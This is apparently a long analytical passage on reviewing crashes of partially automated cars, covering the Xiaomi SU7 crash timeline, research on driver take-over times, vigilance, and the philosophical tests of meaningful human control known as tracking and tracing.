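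Xiaomi published a timeline three days later, and the Chinese newspaper article *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧* (孙 and 张, 2025) reproduced it. The table arranges the timeline in the same rows as the Tempe crash.

| Clock time | Before 22:44:24 | 22:44:24 | 22:44:25 | 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 116 km/h | Starts to fall | Unknown | About 97 km/h at impact |
| **Hazard** | Unknown when the barrier came into view | Ahead of the car | Ahead of the car | Struck |
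| **Driving system** | Engaged from 22:27:17; first detection unknown | Starts to slow the car | Disengages | Off |
| **Warnings** | Distraction alert at 22:28:17; hands-on-wheel prompt at 22:36:48 | Obstacle warning | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Driver** | Gaze unknown | Unknown | Turns the wheel 22° left; brake pedal at 31% | Turns the wheel 1° right; brake pedal at 38% |

上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) calculated an interval of two to four seconds between the warning and the impact. The times are in whole seconds, so that range is approximate. Another Chinese newspaper article, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), put the car about 64 metres from the obstacle when the warning sounded. A car travelling at 116 km/h covers almost exactly that distance in two seconds, so someone may have calculated the figure from the timeline instead of measuring it.

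The Xiaomi timeline gives the time of the warning, but not the time when the car first detected the obstacle. 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) took it to mean that the car recognised the obstacle about two seconds before the crash, but the sensors may have picked up the barrier earlier without the system treating it as a threat. In Tempe, the first detection came more than five seconds before the alert. The timeline also does not establish when a driver watching the road could have seen the roadworks, so a reviewer cannot judge whether the Xiaomi's driver was paying attention.

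Several news reports described the last seconds as a change of control. SpaceDaily carried an agency report that the car had "handed control to the driver", and electrive's *Xiaomi crash in China raises questions about autopilot* (2025) reported that the system had switched off shortly before the crash. In Xiaomi's account, the driver took over after the warning. In all three versions she had operational control at impact, but that is little evidence of what she could do with it. If the car was 64 metres away and could brake as hard as the Volvo in Tempe, it would have needed about 58 metres to stop, leaving her roughly 0.2 seconds to reach full braking.

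A take-over counts as a transfer of control only if it leaves the person enough time to prevent the crash. Otherwise, the reviewer should record when the system disengaged and treat the hazard as one that arose while the system was driving. The Tempe operator's last-moment steering also disengaged Uber's system, but only 0.02 seconds before impact, so it would be unreasonable to classify that crash as one under manual control. The Xiaomi driver's brake readings show that she did not press the pedal fully. A reviewer who considered only her last action might blame her for that without asking why the warning came so late.

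Xiaomi also said that its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks and animals. According to *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸*, the braking did not activate in this crash. The examples that 南方都市报 reported did not include concrete barriers, so it remains unclear why the braking did not activate.

Nearly all of this timeline came from the car's manufacturer. Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident”* presents it as a summary of what Xiaomi gave the police, and Shen reported that the company handed over its logs on 31 March. Authorities in the city of Tongling set up a special team to investigate, but police had published no findings when 上观新闻 covered the crash on 7 April. The timeline therefore remains provisional.

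In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7 Standard cars, nearly a third of all SU7s delivered, according to Wu (2025), in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* reported that, with the motorway feature on, some cars might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle rare extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in. Xiaomi was to correct this with a software update. The defect described is consistent with a late warning at roadworks, but it does not establish why this car hit the barrier.

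## Judging whether a person could have intervened

The timeline shows how long the hazard was visible before the impact. A reviewer compares this with the time a person would have needed to notice the hazard, decide what to do, act and stop the car. If the person would have needed more time than was available, they could not have prevented the crash by braking.

### The time a driver needs

While a driver reacts, the car keeps travelling at its original speed *v* and covers a distance of *vt*, where *t* is the reaction time. Adding the braking distance at deceleration *a* gives the total stopping distance:

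*d = vt + v²/2a*

Dividing by *v* gives the time needed before impact, *t + v/2a*. The formula applies as written when the obstacle is stationary. If the car is catching up with a vehicle moving at a steady speed, *v* is the difference between the two speeds.

The judgment depends heavily on the reaction time assumed. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.8 to 1.3 seconds as the normal braking reaction time for a manual driver in an urgent and surprising situation. It also cites an experiment by M. S. Young and others in which a Level 2 system failed to respond to a braking car ahead, and the supervising drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than manual drivers. Adding the two ranges gives 1.8 to 2.8 seconds for a supervising driver.

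The table applies both ranges to a car travelling at 64 km/h (17.8 m/s) that brakes at 7 m/s². The braking itself takes 22.6 metres in every row.

| Driver | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, faster | 0.8 s | 14.2 m | 36.8 m | 2.1 s |
| Manual, slower | 1.3 s | 23.1 m | 45.7 m | 2.6 s |
| Supervising, faster | 1.8 s | 32.0 m | 54.6 m | 3.1 s |
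| Supervising, slower | 2.8 s | 49.8 m | 72.4 m | 4.1 s |

Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view 50 metres ahead, which gives the driver 2.8 seconds. A manual driver stops with four metres to spare even at the slower reaction time. A supervising driver hits the lorry at about 29 km/h with the faster reaction time and at almost full speed with the slower one. According to Paula and colleagues, experts who reconstruct crashes for courts use manual reaction times even when a Level 2 system was on. Those experts would find that this driver could have stopped, while a reviewer who used the supervising range would find that the driver could not.

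The range of reaction times for supervising drivers is uncertain. Paula and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it braked about as quickly as manual drivers. Such a driver could have avoided the lorry. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the company had prepared the driver, and should run the calculation with a range of reaction times. Sometimes the answer is the same across the whole range. In Tempe, for example, about 2.8 seconds passed between the car reaching the straight and the last moment for braking, which is just enough for even the slowest reaction in the table.

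When an obstacle is too close for braking to avoid it, a driver can sometimes steer around it if there is room beside it. Manual drivers start to steer within 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, slightly sooner than they brake. A supervising driver whose hands are off the wheel must first put them back, which took about 0.3 seconds in one experiment that Paula and colleagues cite.

### Take-over times in experiments

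*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of take-over experiments, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a warning or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 for Level 2 and 2.80 for higher levels. Drivers can be very slow when nothing is urgent. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20 seconds on average.

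Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. The figures for closed eyes and for audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit or collision | 1.35 s longer |
| A device in the driver's hand | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
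| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| A warning, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| The driver's second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| An audible warning, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 s shorter |

Drivers who have more time to take over tend to take longer, so these experiments do not simply measure how fast people can act. Zhang and colleagues called for further research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A reviewer of a crash that unfolded in three seconds should therefore look for experiments with similar urgency. In the most urgent situations, where drivers generally had eight seconds or less, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average.

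*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a more recent analysis of 51 studies, partly contradicts this. Urgent requests were associated with 36.7% longer take-over times, although warnings in general were associated with much shorter ones. Quicker take-overs also came with sharper braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. A driver who reacts quickly may still react badly, so reaction time alone cannot establish that someone could have avoided a crash.

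The averages also don't show how slow some drivers are. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report measures how much the averages differ, not how much individual people differ. Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If a driver had 2.5 seconds to react and the mean is 2.14, a reviewer should conclude that many drivers would have reacted in time and some would not.

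At Level 3, the time available to the driver starts with the system's takeover request. According to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and ten seconds is probably adequate.

### Failures without a warning

In a silent failure, the driving system gives the person no warning. Take-over experiments have rarely covered such failures, although a Level 2 driver has to be ready for them. Only 34 of the 520 average take-over times collected by Zhang and colleagues came from tests without a take-over request.

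The most encouraging results come from *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). Volunteers supervised a simulated car on a bend. In each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error, which could be negligible or severe, and the volunteers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The car left the road in only 0.25% of trials, even though the volunteers had to listen for target letters in some of them. However, they knew their task was to keep the car on the road, and they never had to watch for long.

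Mole and colleagues also found that drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond for every extra second before the car would have left the road. Around 61% of the variation in the remaining safety margin was within individual drivers, and 35% was between them. Evidence that a driver normally reacts quickly is therefore of limited use, because the same person may respond quickly to one failure and slowly to the next. When the researchers used this variation to simulate plausible failures on real roads, their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

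Paula and colleagues found much worse performance in a simulator study of 32 drivers, which reproduced a problem they had seen in road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla. After almost nine kilometres without trouble, the car entered a bend that needed more steering than the system was permitted to apply, and it drifted across the centre line. An oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away, and a warning appeared about a third of a second after the test car crossed the line. One driver, who distrusted such systems, was steering manually. None of the other 31 kept the car in its lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, and all of them said the car was close to the line or crossing it when they realised they had to act.

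These drivers had no other task to distract them. A driver who sees the car moving towards the line, or towards a stationary lorry, still has to work out whether the system is about to correct itself. Mole and colleagues describe research in which drivers braked later when adaptive cruise control failed than they did in manual driving. In one model that explains this delay, drivers ignore the approach of another vehicle as long as they expect the system to deal with it. A reviewer who measures the time a driver had to react from the moment the hazard came into view should allow for this delay.

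Paula and colleagues also tested phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. A lorry was following closely, and the driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so, although half of the group had received an information sheet based on the manufacturers' manuals. An instruction in a manual is therefore weak evidence that a driver could follow it in an emergency.

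*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator study, exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each. The hazards included roadworks, a pedestrian crossing against a red light and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds. In about 15% of the cases analysed, the driver never took over. This was more common at night and when another object initially hid the hazard. Some drivers had a windscreen display that marked the objects the system had detected. It improved their awareness of the situation but had no significant direct effect on whether they took over.

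Wang and colleagues counted the other 85% of cases as successful take-overs because the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so these drivers would not necessarily have avoided a crash. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of almost a second. If this is the time left before the collision, many drivers took over too late to stop, since a driver braking from 64 km/h at 7 m/s² must start about 1.3 seconds before impact.

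### Take-overs on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of take-overs by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle, and excluded planned turns and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, usually by less than a tenth of a second.

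Danger often increased after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 take-overs in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the take-over than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged, so a driver needs time after the take-over to bring the situation under control. The 1.2 seconds is not a reaction time, because most drivers were already acting.

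The drivers also braked more gently than the worked example assumes. In the 323 cases that reviewers labelled as a rapid approach to the vehicle ahead, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% exceeded 5 m/s². Some of these drivers may not have needed to brake harder, but a reviewer who assumes full braking from the first touch of the pedal is still assuming an unusually good response. At 5 m/s², the braking distance from 64 km/h is 31.6 metres, compared with 22.6 metres in the worked example.

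Wang and Zhou's recordings include only occasions on which somebody took over, so they leave out drivers who never noticed the hazard. They also lack a common starting signal from which to measure reaction time, so they cannot replace the simulator figures in the calculation.

### Applying simulator times to a real crash

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars. Paula and colleagues cite research that drivers' decisions in simulators carry over well to the road, but drivers probably react faster in experiments than they would in a crash, partly because they expect something to happen. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues practised one silent failure and then met six more, whereas an owner may drive for months without seeing one. Since people took control a full second faster at the second attempt, results from repeated trials are a poor guide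 to how quickly a driver responds to a first failure.

Other features of the studies can instead make measured responses slower than those on real roads. Drivers may act with less urgency because a simulated crash injures nobody, and long warnings give them no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so a driver who was holding it might have responded faster than their averages.

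The participants may also differ from the driver in the crash. Paula and colleagues studied drivers aged 24 to 46 because they expected people of 55 and over to react more slowly, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. A reviewer should be wary of adding a fixed time allowance for an older driver and of treating results from young volunteers as typical of everyone.

Differences in take-over time between conditions are probably more reliable than the exact times. There is good evidence that holding a phone delays a take-over, but not that a particular driver needed 2.3 seconds rather than 2.0. If the time available falls within the plausible range of take-over times, the reviewer should record that it is uncertain whether the driver could have intervened.

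### Why supervising drivers lose attention

All these calculations assume that the person is at least trying to watch the road. That is hard to sustain when almost nothing happens, and psychologists call the resulting decline in performance the vigilance decrement. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, explain that partially automated driving on a motorway is monotonous and gives drivers very little to do, which leaves them less able to respond to threats. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes a hypothesis that too little work lowers a person's arousal.

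In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, researchers measured drivers' attention by recording electrical activity in the brain. They found one decline early in automated driving, which they attributed to the low demands of the task, and another after prolonged driving at any level of automation. A reviewer therefore should not assume that a driver was attentive because the system had been on for only a few minutes. The later decline also affects manual drivers, so not all fatigue is due to automation.

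People in this state are more likely to become drowsy or look for something else to do, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. Phone use can therefore be a result of lost vigilance as well as a cause of inattention.

Drivers' growing trust in the system adds to the problem. Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study in which drivers took their hands off the wheel more as they became familiar with the system, and a survey in which 90% of participants regularly used Level 2 features without knowing the limits described in the manual. Each uneventful trip gives drivers more reason to expect the system to cope, even in situations it cannot handle.

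Automation also changes the driving task. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) counts the types of behaviour that driving demands of a newly qualified driver. Moving from manual driving to Level 2 reduced the number of routine skills from 128 to 114 but increased the number of behaviours for unfamiliar situations from 65 to 81. These counts come from training documents and other literature, not from measurements of drivers. They suggest that a Level 2 driver has less to do for most of the trip but faces more situations that need deliberate thought.

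The volunteers in the study by Mole and colleagues showed that inattention is not inevitable. The research supports predicting that many supervisors will lose attention at some point, but it cannot establish that a particular person had lost it before a crash.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot do

Many cars monitor whether drivers are holding the wheel, as a way to keep them attentive. Under the international rules that Paula and colleagues describe, a Level 2 driver can let go of the wheel for 15 seconds before the first prompt. At 100 km/h the car covers more than 400 metres in that time. The prompt may discourage long periods of inattention, but it comes too late to interrupt the lapses of a few seconds that lead to many crashes.

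The prompts may also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) reports tests of three 2018 cars on a motorway and a closed track. The cars were supposed to prompt drivers to hold the wheel about every 25 seconds, but the timing varied widely between cars and between runs of the same car. The cars did best on extreme curves and worst on apparently simpler tasks, such as detecting that they had left their lane. The tests are six years old and covered only three cars, so they do not describe current models. But they show why a reviewer should look for a logged alert instead of relying on the manufacturer's description of when one should sound.

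A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect a glance at a phone that a steering sensor would miss, but its benefit depends on how soon the alarm sounds. Suppose the alarm sounds after the driver has looked away for three seconds, and a hazard appears just as the driver looks down. If the driver then needs the 3.1 to 4.1 seconds in the table, the hazard must be visible for six or seven seconds before impact for the alarm to prevent the crash. The alarm could prevent a crash with a long, clear approach, but not one in which a pedestrian steps out two seconds before impact.

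Cameras also record where people look but cannot show what they understand. The undistracted drivers in the bend experiment still acted too late to stay in their lane. Footage of a driver watching the road is good evidence that the driver was not neglecting the task, but it does not prove that the driver could have intervened.

### When the person could have acted but did not

When a driver was using a phone as the car approached a stationary lorry, the reviewer first repeats the calculation for an attentive supervising driver. If that driver would not have had time to stop either, using the phone broke a rule but did not change the outcome. If an attentive driver would have stopped easily, the person could have prevented the crash. Reviewers disagree about what to conclude when the design of the task made inattention predictable.

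One answer is that the driver neglected a duty they knew about and had accepted by switching the system on, when they could have put the phone down or driven manually. Tesla took a similar position after the 2018 crash in Mountain View, arguing in a statement quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Unsafe At Any Level* that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise", and that it had broken none because the driver knew that Autopilot was imperfect. Experts who reconstruct crashes for courts reason similarly. Paula and colleagues explain that these experts must assume an ideal driver who is neither inattentive nor distracted. If that driver would have avoided the collision, the actual driver's delay counts as inattention and increases their share of the fault.

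A practical reason for this standard is that hardly any driver could fail a comparison with the average distracted driver. Holding a device also adds its own delay, which averaged 1.33 seconds in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, or about 24 metres of travel at 64 km/h.

The opposing view is that a designer creates a control gap by relying on people to do something they predictably cannot sustain. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor for extended periods. It compares Level 2 driving to working with a teammate who alone has the instructions, may stop without notice and will leave you with all the blame. It argues that drivers were not exclusively to blame for the crashes, because a designer can be liable for failing to take a precaution when scientists already knew how its absence led to such accidents.

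A reviewer can accept both answers, because one is about what this person could have done and the other is about whether the arrangement worked for the people who had to use it. A driver who ignored repeated alarms to watch a film may have been negligent even if many other drivers would also have stopped paying attention.

Some predictable lapses are more excusable than others. Drifting attention after an hour of uneventful driving is close to what vigilance research describes, whereas a driver who starts a video before setting off has chosen to do so before automation could dull their attention. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer can examine the length and timing of the lapse, the driver's earlier glances, any alarms, and recordings of other people doing the same job. If those recordings show that most supervisors regularly looked away for several seconds, the reviewer should conclude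 both that this person failed to act and that the design depended on attention that people were unlikely to sustain.

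## Two philosophical tests of human control

A supervising driver who could not have braked in time had little control over the car. Other people may still have had some, such as the engineers who wrote its braking rules or the authority that decided where it could drive. Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether anyone had control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it. In brief, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people (tracking), and someone must understand the system and recognise their own responsibility for it (tracing).

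Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that meaningful control requires more than having a person present. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop", but may not know enough to judge whether to press it. Even a person whose actions affect what happens may lack control, because they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or do not know what the system can do.

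### From controlling oneself to controlling a machine

The two conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as brain activity and upbringing. They call the process that leads to an action its mechanism. A person has "guidance control" over an action if its mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

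Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate responsiveness with an agoraphobic man who could safely rescue someone in the street. He knows that he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to go outside. His mechanism lets him recognise the reason to help but does not lead him to act on it. According to *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that lets a person recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and leads them to act on those reasons in at least some. One good or bad action is therefore weak evidence of responsiveness, which depends on what the same mechanism would do in other circumstances.

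A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. This requires them to believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so they are responsible for the outcome. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but through a mechanism that belongs to someone else.

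To extend this theory to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who argue that the mind can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If so, an automated car can be part of the mechanism through which people act on the road. That mechanism also includes the driver who sets the destination, the software that detects obstacles, the engineers who wrote it, the road signs and the traffic laws. They turn the theory's requirement of responsiveness to reasons into a test called tracking, and its requirement of ownership into a test called tracing.

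Fischer and Ravizza considered one person at a time, so it was obvious whose reasons mattered and who might own the mechanism. The extension makes both less clear, because many people shape a car's behaviour and they want different things from it.

### Tracking

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer win match point on television and switches off, believing that Federer has won this year's final. Rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final too, so the belief turns out to be true, but it isn't knowledge because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

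Applied to a car and a pedestrian, this gives two conditions:

- If a pedestrian were in the way, the car would slow down or steer around them.
- If nobody were in the way, the car would not do so.

Both must hold across a wide range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. Similarly, a car whose software recognised pedestrians by the stripes of the crossing would stop correctly at every crossing but fail everywhere else.

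A system has to track people's reasons as well as physical facts. If a council lowers the speed limit outside a school, a car that tracks the council's reasons will slow down there, even though the road looks the same. No system will respond perfectly, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that the "system" is the whole arrangement of people, vehicles, roads and rules, and that designers can build responsiveness into any part of it. The car itself need not understand human reasons. For instance, a row of bollards can carry out a council's decision to keep cars out of a shopping street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it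 has a lane to itself. The same car could therefore pass the tracking test on one road and fail it on another, so the reviewer needs to know the operating domain.

### Whose reasons count, and in what order

The 2018 definition requires only that the reasons be human. For driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected a system to be able to follow all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

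Mecacci and Santoni de Sio added a "proximity scale", which ranks reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. They observe that one action can have several correct explanations. A car may turn right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, but also because she plans to go home, wants an early night and hopes to do well at work the next day. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake, are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons are more complex and usually take effect through simpler ones. They include a driver's plans and, further along the scale, a society's norms and values.

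Only the relative order of reasons on the scale matters. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason. The scale overlaps with Michon's three levels of control, because operational control involves proximal reasons and strategic control involves plans. Unlike Michon's levels, the scale also includes people who are not in the car, such as designers and legislators.

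The scale helps explain why a working brake pedal is not enough for meaningful human control. A Level 2 car tracks its driver's proximal reasons well, since it slows down when she brakes and turns when she steers, but so does a car with no automation. She also plans to get home safely, and if her attention lapses and the car does not detect a hazard, neither her actions nor the car's respond to that plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons.

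They also sketch two rules that a highly automated car might follow when reasons conflict. The car would respond to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it would follow the most proximal reason that remains.

Suppose Nadia is late for a train, and her car is driving itself at 70 km/h along a country road. She presses the accelerator just as a man steps out from behind a stopped bus, 24 metres ahead. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid centre line makes it illegal to enter. Even if the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it needs 27 metres to stop and will hit the man at about 23 km/h. It could avoid him by steering across the line.

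| Reason | Whose reason | Place on the scale | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up now | Nadia's | Most proximal | Accelerating |
| Reach the station without a crash | Nadia's | More distal | Steering around the man |
| Do not cross a solid line | The legislature's | More distal still | Braking in the lane |
| Protect human life | Society's, including the man's | Most distal | Steering around the man |

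Nadia wants to speed up, but this conflicts with her own plan to arrive without a crash, so the car ignores the pedal. Steering around the man would serve her plan, but the rule about the solid line forbids it, and that rule is more distal than her plan. If these were the only reasons, the car would brake in its lane and hit him. Protecting human life is even more distal, so it overrides the rule, and the car crosses the line.

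The outcome depends on how someone listed the reasons. If an engineer had recorded the pedestrian's safety as the pedestrian's immediate wish not to be hit, it would be a proximal reason, and the traffic rule would override it. The scale ranks reasons by their distance from the car's behaviour, not by their importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the two rules only as an example, and note that other rules could give more weight to drivers' freedom.

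Members of the Delft group have taken different positions on breaking traffic rules. The 2018 paper expected full compliance. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) say that crossing a solid line to avoid a collision might be acceptable and even desirable, but they doubt that cars will soon be able to judge when breaking a rule is justified. They also object to letting cars copy the routine rule-breaking of human drivers, because designers, rather than elected legislators, would then be deciding which laws matter.

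Changing the road could prevent most such conflicts. If the speed limit near the bus stop were 50 km/h, Nadia's car would need only about 14 metres to stop and could obey the rule without hitting the man.

### Tracing

Philosophers speak of "tracing" when a person is responsible for something they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to react properly during a crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

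When a machine is involved, responsibility for a crash may lie with people who were nowhere near it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, he ought to check that the system will let him do his duty in an emergency. He also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them caused a problem he could not have found, that person may be responsible instead. Designers should therefore make it reasonably easy for users to check what a system will let them do.

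A system passes the tracing test only if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also recognises that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the same person to have both kinds of understanding because the test is meant to prevent harm as well as to allocate blame. An engineer who knows that a sensor fails in heavy rain, and who regards this as her responsibility, has both the knowledge and the motive to act before anyone gets hurt.

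A person who is merely "in the position to understand" these things also meets the 2018 definition. On a lenient reading, that might include a driver who has never read the manual in the glovebox. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue in the same paper that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are their own, however strict their legal duty. This supports a stricter reading, so a reviewer should look for evidence of what people knew and accepted, not only of what the company told them.

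### Knowing about a system and being able to use it

The person must also be able to act on what they know. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish theoretical knowledge of how a system works ("know-that") from practical skill in using it ("know-how"). A driver may know that her car's lane-keeping feature cannot steer through tight bends and still react too late when the car drifts across the line. An experienced test driver may correct the drift without being able to explain what caused it.

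Instructions mainly provide theoretical knowledge, which may not be enough in an emergency, as the phantom-braking experiment by Paula and colleagues showed. Skill usually takes practice, and an owner may get none at handling a failure that happens once in several years.

The Delft project also held a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners. They objected to the way manufacturers were introducing driver assistance, because nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that buyers understood it. Some doubted that driving lessons could teach people to supervise automation. The group was small, but its complaint closely matches the tracing test. If no one teaches drivers, they may bear all the responsibility for a system that only the manufacturer understands.

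### Passing one test and failing the other

A system can pass either test without passing the other, as some invented cases show.

**Tracking without tracing.** A town runs a driverless shuttle that gives way to pedestrians, obeys the traffic rules and pulls over when its view is poor. The company that built it has closed. Its former engineers know how the software makes decisions but no longer feel responsible for it. The town's transport manager accepts full responsibility but does not know what the software can and cannot do. The shuttle behaves as everyone would want, but nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for it, so a new hazard on the route might go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

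**Tracing without tracking.** An engineer tests a prototype car she built. She knows that it often misses cyclists at dusk, accepts responsibility for any injury and plans to finish by mid-afternoon. A traffic jam delays the car until evening, and it fails to slow for a cyclist. Responsibility traces clearly to her, but the car did not respond to the cyclist's safety or to her wish to protect cyclists.

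A car can fail both the tracking and tracing tests. For example, a manufacturer knows that its Level 2 feature cannot detect stationary lorries, but its managers consider crashes the customer's responsibility because customers accept this in the terms of use. A customer takes that responsibility seriously but believes the car can detect everything she can see. The car then drives towards a parked lorry without braking. It has failed to track her plan to get home safely, and no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

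Systems usually meet each condition to some extent. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to use tracking and tracing as criteria for assessing how much meaningful human control a system is under, and the Delft group later developed a scoring table for tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whether the person who satisfies tracing must be one of the people whose reasons the system tracks.

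### Objections about which reasons count

The theory's most obvious weakness, as Nadia's case shows, is that two reviewers who agree on every fact can reach different verdicts because they start with different lists of reasons. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, presents similar questions from an article by Scott Robbins. He asks which humans count, whether designers, operators, governments and the people affected each have the control they need, and what a person is supposed to control, such as the system's training data, inputs or outputs.

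The defenders accept that the theory is incomplete in this respect. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think the choice of people and reasons is mostly up to society, and that no one could or should standardise it once and for all. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also expect reasonable people and policy-makers to disagree. They give the example of John, an invented driver whose car forces him to stop and help at an accident when he would rather go home. They add that they are not necessarily advocating such cars. Work on how a car should weigh reasons continues at Delft, for example in Suryana's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

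The defenders' answer is reasonable for a general theory, since a philosophical definition cannot settle how much a city should inconvenience drivers to protect pedestrians. It is less helpful to a reviewer, who has to judge a particular car. The reviewer can at least write down the relevant reasons, and whose they are, before examining how the car behaved. Almost any list would include traffic law and the safety of everyone on the road, so many verdicts will not depend on the disputed reasons.

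Veluwenkamp found a deeper ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A driver who believes the road is clear and wants to arrive early has a motivating reason to accelerate. If a child is standing behind a parked van, the driver also has a normative reason to slow down, although he does not know the child is there. A car that tracked his motivating reasons would speed up.

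The Delft papers often describe reasons as intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative reasons instead, because its underlying account of responsibility depends on them. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, such as a craving and the belief that a drug will satisfy it, but lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons he has to stop. The argument is convincing for crash review, where it would be odd to describe a car as under control because it did what its driver mistakenly intended.

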